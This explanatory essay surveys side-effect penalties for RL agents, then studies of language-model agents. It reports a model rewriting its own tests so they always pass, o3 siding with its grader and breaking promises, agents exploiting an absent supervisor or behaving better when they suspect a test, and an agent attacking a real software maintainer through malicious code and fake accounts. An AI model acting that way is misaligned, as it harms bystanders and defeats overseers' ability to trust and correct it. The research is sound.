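Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then adapted AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. For the first 100,000 steps the agent moved at random, and the researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. This one compressed each view of the board into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to increase that number, and the last 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty,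 while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared the result with PPO trained on the task reward alone:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

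Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, and the auxiliary goal had no meaning a person would recognise. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage.

Agents trained with a much simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused less damage than AUP agents on two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the board kept changing whatever the agent did, so an agent trained with the simpler penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

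The gains had limits. The researchers tested the agents on the same sets of eight levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but one version of AUP still reduced damage without lowering reward when every episode used a new level. Extra auxiliary goals had helped in the small grids, but using four or eight didn't help here. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. AUP also doesn't prevent damage while the agent is learning.

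### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a similar penalty from a different argument. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks.

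Each possible future task i is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If the agent needs Nᵢ steps to get there, the task is worth γ to the power Nᵢ, or 0 if it can't get there. When the current task ends, the agent receives

β × average over tasks i of γ^Nᵢ

Before that, it receives 1 − γ times this amount at each step. Ignoring discounting, a taxi can still carry out all of its future tasks if it hits nobody, but only half of them if it hits the pedestrian. The weight must again exceed 4.

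This version gives the agent a reason to interfere, because an uneaten dish leaves more tasks open. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. A future task counts only once both agents have completed it, so its value is γ raised to the larger of their two step counts. Tasks that would have become impossible anyway no longer matter. They prove that, in worlds without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere and gives the same incentives as relative reachability. It therefore protects a pedestrian who recovers no better than relative reachability does.

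They tested the method in the sushi restaurant, the vase and box worlds, and a puzzle where the agent collects coins among movable boxes. The exact method with the do-nothing comparison caused no interference or side effects in any world where it could run, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle, but it caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty. In the vase world, the approximation broke the vase in about one in eight episodes.

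Krakovna and colleagues reject the stepwise baseline, which *Penalizing side effects* had recommended. In their example, an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase counts as the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and leaves it open. If the penalty instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to close the door.

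Closing the door is a form of offsetting, and it is desirable here because it undoes a side effect. Offsetting that undoes the task is bad, but neither baseline contains the information needed to tell the two apart.

Their method of choosing β is more practical than tuning it on a hidden score. They took the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90 percent of it for the approximate version. Moving carries no penalty in their grids, so a detour doesn't reduce the task reward. The taxi, however, earns its full 16 points only by driving through the pedestrian, so its designers would first have to decide how much of the return they are willing to give up.

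### Whose options count?

All of these methods measure what the agent itself can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, object that other people have different abilities and needs, and that harm to them may leave the agent's own options untouched. They propose counting other people's expected returns instead. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × expected future return of the others

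The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. The agent doesn't need to know exactly who else is there or what they want. It can average over a list of possibilities, or consider only the worst one. It can also ignore improvements over the starting state, so that it avoids harm but gets no reward for helping.

They tried the method in a simulated kitchen, where a robot prepares food and another agent cooks afterwards. The table gives the extra steps for the robot, then for the next cook:

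| Situation | Task reward only | Robot considers its own future tasks | Robot considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fridge spoils the food | 0, can't cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Next cook has a peanut allergy | 0, can't cook | 1, can't cook | 2, 0 |
| Next cook needs the salt and is short | 0, can't cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the allergy case, a robot that considers only its own future tasks cleans the kitchen but doesn't disinfect it, because the robot has no allergy. In the salt case, it puts the salt on the top shelf, which it can reach easily but the next cook can't. The middle column is based on the method of Krakovna and colleagues but omits their do-nothing comparison, so it isn't a test of the full method. That comparison was meant to prevent interference, though, and wouldn't have given the robot any information about an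 allergy.

This approach can also protect a pedestrian who recovers. Suppose the pedestrian's future is worth 100 if they are unhurt, 70 after an injury that heals, and 0 if they die. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, the taxi avoids a fatal collision if α₂ is above 0.02, since 0.02 × 100 = 2. It avoids the injury, which is a loss of 30, if α₂ is above about 0.067. The same calculation could cover a splash or a blocked driveway without anyone listing them.

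However, someone has to supply the 100, the 70 and the 0. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong estimate of what others value could lead to harmful behaviour, and that different people's returns may not be on comparable scales. The method also counts only what happens after the agent finishes, so it ignores pain that ends before the drop-off. In some versions, an agent that has harmed someone can do better by never finishing, because it then avoids the penalty. The researchers prove that this can't happen with their main formula if there is no discounting and every step has a negative reward.

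An earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also lets the others act at the same time and adds their rewards at every step. In one example, two agents share a key that both need to make a box. If α₂ is very small, the first agent leaves with the key, and the two returns are −24 and −123. Returning the key takes the first agent one extra step and saves the other agent 90 points, so the first agent does this once α₂ exceeds 1/90, and the returns become −25 and −33. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, which swaps the two returns and leaves the total at −58.

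A high caring coefficient can make an agent interfere with others again. In another test, three agents walk to the same exit. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone crosses it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the first agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too.

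### Recent work and real vehicles

Two papers from 2025 still use the same components. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses the stepwise baseline and subtracts the average of the negative changes across several value functions, so it doesn't penalise improvements. *Focused Skill Discovery* trains agents to control chosen parts of their world and penalises them for moving anything else away from its starting value. This penalty could encourage agents to interfere wherever people also move things. It also has the same maximum for every variable, so a pedestrian's health would count for no more than the position of a door.

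In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati applied an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents on software and text-game benchmarks. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, and the penalty's weight rises after each failure.

No published work appears to test an impact penalty on a real vehicle or robot. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that such penalties work only in relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. SafeLife, also a grid world, is a partial exception because its agents see only a window of 25 by 25 cells.

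The baseline would also be much harder to compute on a street. *Penalizing side effects* used a perfect model to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A taxi would need to predict, for every action it considers, what each nearby pedestrian and driver would have done if it had not taken that action.

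## Language-model agents that already know what counts as harm

The taxi trained with a table of values had no information about pedestrians except what its reward contained. A large language model was trained on text that includes accident reports and traffic law, and if someone asks whether a taxi may run a person over to save two moves, it will answer no. Companies now use such models as agents that write software and run commands over many steps. If the designers forget to penalise a harm, the model may still avoid it, because it has learned from text that people object to that harm.

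Whether a language-model agent avoids harm that it can recognize depends on how that knowledge affects its choice of action. An agent can correctly answer questions about whether something is harmful and still give the harm no weight when it picks its next step.

### Imitation and reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, argues that reinforcement learning doesn't supply this weight by default. His argument covers agents that choose actions by reinforcement learning or by search (planning ahead through possible actions). These algorithms look for whatever scores best, and no step in them refers to the programmer's intent. In one of his examples, a program that evolved to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board won by requesting moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. This did no damage because the program could affect nothing outside the game. Byrnes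 expects an equally single-minded agent that could carry out plans in the real world to be callous towards people.

Byrnes argues by analogy that an agent clever enough to understand what its designers meant would not necessarily act on that understanding. If aliens announced that they had created humans and had meant them to eat their children, people would understand the intention and still refuse to follow it.

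He exempts today's language models because they get most of their behaviour from imitation. They learn to predict human writing, then train on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning plays a smaller part. A taxi that copied careful drivers would go around pedestrians because the drivers did, even if there were no penalty for hitting them.

The worry is that more reinforcement learning will erode what imitation supplied. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that imitation alone leaves the taxi with a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving straight through the pedestrian on the 5-by-5 grid. The designers then train it on the usual reward, which gives 16 for the straight route and 14 for the detour, and they subtract a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour:

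expected return − τ × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitated policy, and τ is its weight. Under the best policy, each route's probability is its original probability times exp(return / τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| τ | Chance of driving through the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

Imitation works here like a collision penalty of τ × ln 999, or about 6.9τ points. This exceeds the break-even penalty of 2 only if τ is above 0.29. In the one-lane street, where driving through returns 216 points more than waiting, τ would have to be above 31. The penalty depends on how rarely people cause the harm, not on how bad the harm is.

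*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model had to combine some numbers to reach a target, and it returned both a solution and a test to check it. It got full reward if its solution passed its own test. Before reinforcement learning, it cheated on 4.7 percent of attempts. Afterwards, on most attempts, it replaced the test with one that always passed.

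The researchers then penalised that trick. The model stopped using it, but on about 26 percent of attempts it deleted the check that each number appears only once, which the penalty didn't cover. A method that confined the learning from flagged attempts to a few added neurons, then deleted those neurons after training, reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. This only partly supports the worry about erosion, because the cheating hurt nobody and the researchers had first trained the model on data that made it try cheating more consistently.

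### The grid worlds as text

Researchers can compare language models with the older agents in the test worlds of Leike and colleagues. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, by Çağatan and Zhao, presents nine of these worlds as grids of text characters. The prompt tells the model which character it is and that it can move up, down, left or right, but doesn't mention a goal, a reward or any danger. The model sees its last four steps, writes out its reasoning and picks a move. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps.

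Four models played 100 episodes of each world without training on them. The table gives their average visible reward and hidden score in the box world and in the supervisor world, where the visible reward penalises the shortcut only if a supervisor is present.

| Model | Box: reward | Box: hidden score | Supervisor: reward | Supervisor: hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
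| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 12.3 |

The box world is the suite's test of side effects. Çağatan and Zhao don't regard the gaps there as large, but the hidden score subtracts at most 10 points for the box, and the models lost 6.4 to 9.5 points on average. Qwen3-235B-Thinking lost 9.5, so it must have left the box in a corner in at least 90 percent of its episodes.

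This is weak evidence that language models ignore harms they know about, because nobody learns from reading that a box in the corner of an unlabelled grid is a harm. The supervisor world has a similar problem, since all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have avoided the tile when the supervisor was present, so these models probably didn't know about the penalty. Çağatan and Zhao call such behaviour specification gaming, which is a strong term for an agent whose instructions don't describe the reward.

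A high hidden score can also come from a misunderstanding. In another world, a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down, and the hidden score measures whether the agent accepts this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum. Its reasoning shows that it walked onto the tile because it thought the tile was an item to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model accepted human control.

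In one environment, a model used background knowledge to infer a goal that the reward left out. The boat race rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow and got a hidden score of 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out from the layout that it was on a track and drove laps without being told to, scoring 48.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 without instructions and 22.0 when the prompt asked for laps.

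### Training on the visible reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds, not including the box world. They used GRPO, an algorithm that runs several attempts from the same start and reinforces the ones that did better than the group's average.

In the supervisor world, the two smallest models learned to collect the visible reward, but their hidden scores stayed near zero. The largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to go back and forth over one arrow, and ended with about 22 on the visible reward and 0 on the hidden score.

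The paper correctly concludes that reinforcement learning widens the gap between the two scores, but the hidden scores also rose. Before training, the largest model averaged −62.5 in the supervisor world and −28.7 in the boat race, because it mostly failed at the task. The models had shown no good behaviour in these worlds, so training didn't erode any. It taught them to do the task in a way that ignored the hidden score.

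The cause was a lack of exploration. The models saw the shortcut at once and used it on nearly every attempt, so the algorithm had no safe attempts to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it ten past steps instead of two, and rewarding randomness. None of these changes led the models to the safe route. In the world with water, most of the models learned to walk into it because, as in the four-state world of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, ending the episode early loses fewer points than wandering.

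### Siding with the grader

Unlike the tabular taxi, a language model can also reason about its own reward function. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

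The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy trained on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used a given style:

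gap = logit(rate if the grader prefers it) − logit(rate if the other party prefers it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, they applied the method to models that they had deliberately trained to please one party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everyone.

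Code style is harmless, so the researchers also used a task in which the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
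| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A reward-seeking agent driving a taxi would go around the pedestrian if it believed its grader checked for collisions, even if the reward function had no term for them. If it believed that nobody checked, it might hit the pedestrian despite knowing that the collision would hurt them.

In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning. The o3 versions they studied had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. Both sets of fictional documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its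 starting level, so they may also have made honesty more salient in general.

### An attack on a real software project

None of these experiments put a third party at risk, but a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, accidentally did. In a cybersecurity challenge, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the agent, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

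UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Arghire reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

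While it worked, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. If it had only been mistaken about this, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. With each edited summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

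With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. When it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, which reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition changed the model's behaviour in most cases, while the information that a real person would be harmed had no measurable effect. A taxi driver who behaved this way would usually obey a "no entry" sign but take no account of a pedestrian in the road.

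Six of the seven models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this discrepancy depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the discrepancy was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the action

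In many of the attacks, the models never considered the harm. Their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. A long technical task may not make a model think about the harm the way a direct question does, which could explain much of the difference between its answers and its actions.

When the models did consider the question, they often reasoned badly. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found them most often in Mythos 5's answers. If the models had simply been confused,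 they would probably have made some mistakes in the other direction, so the pattern fits the researchers' hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names motivated reasoning as a problem, along with a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Both make oversight harder. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

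Neither AISI nor Anthropic has reported that Mythos 5's training reward left out harm to bystanders, as the taxi's did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. They add that checking this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The experiment shows that a model can know about a harm without giving it weight, but doesn't show why this happens.

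### Better behaviour in newer models

Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the same experiment. Better training may account for this, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model recognising that it was being tested. It more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and models that mention this generally don't attack. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation matters more.

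The two explanations predict different behaviour in real use. A model that has learned to give weight to bystanders will spare them anywhere, whereas one that behaves well because it suspects a test is more like the agents of Leike and colleagues that avoided the forbidden tile only when the supervisor was present. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for its behaviour to be informative.

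To find out how common such attacks are, AISI also built a larger test of 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. It measures whether a model attacks people or organisations unrelated to its task. Several of the eight models tested did, so the behaviour isn't specific to Mythos 5 or to the circumstances of the original incident.

Evidence from outside deliberate tests is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude. The search found the same four incidents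 and no others as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare across Anthropic's own testing and training, but it doesn't give a rate for agents with real access, because in many of the transcripts the model had no way to reach the internet.
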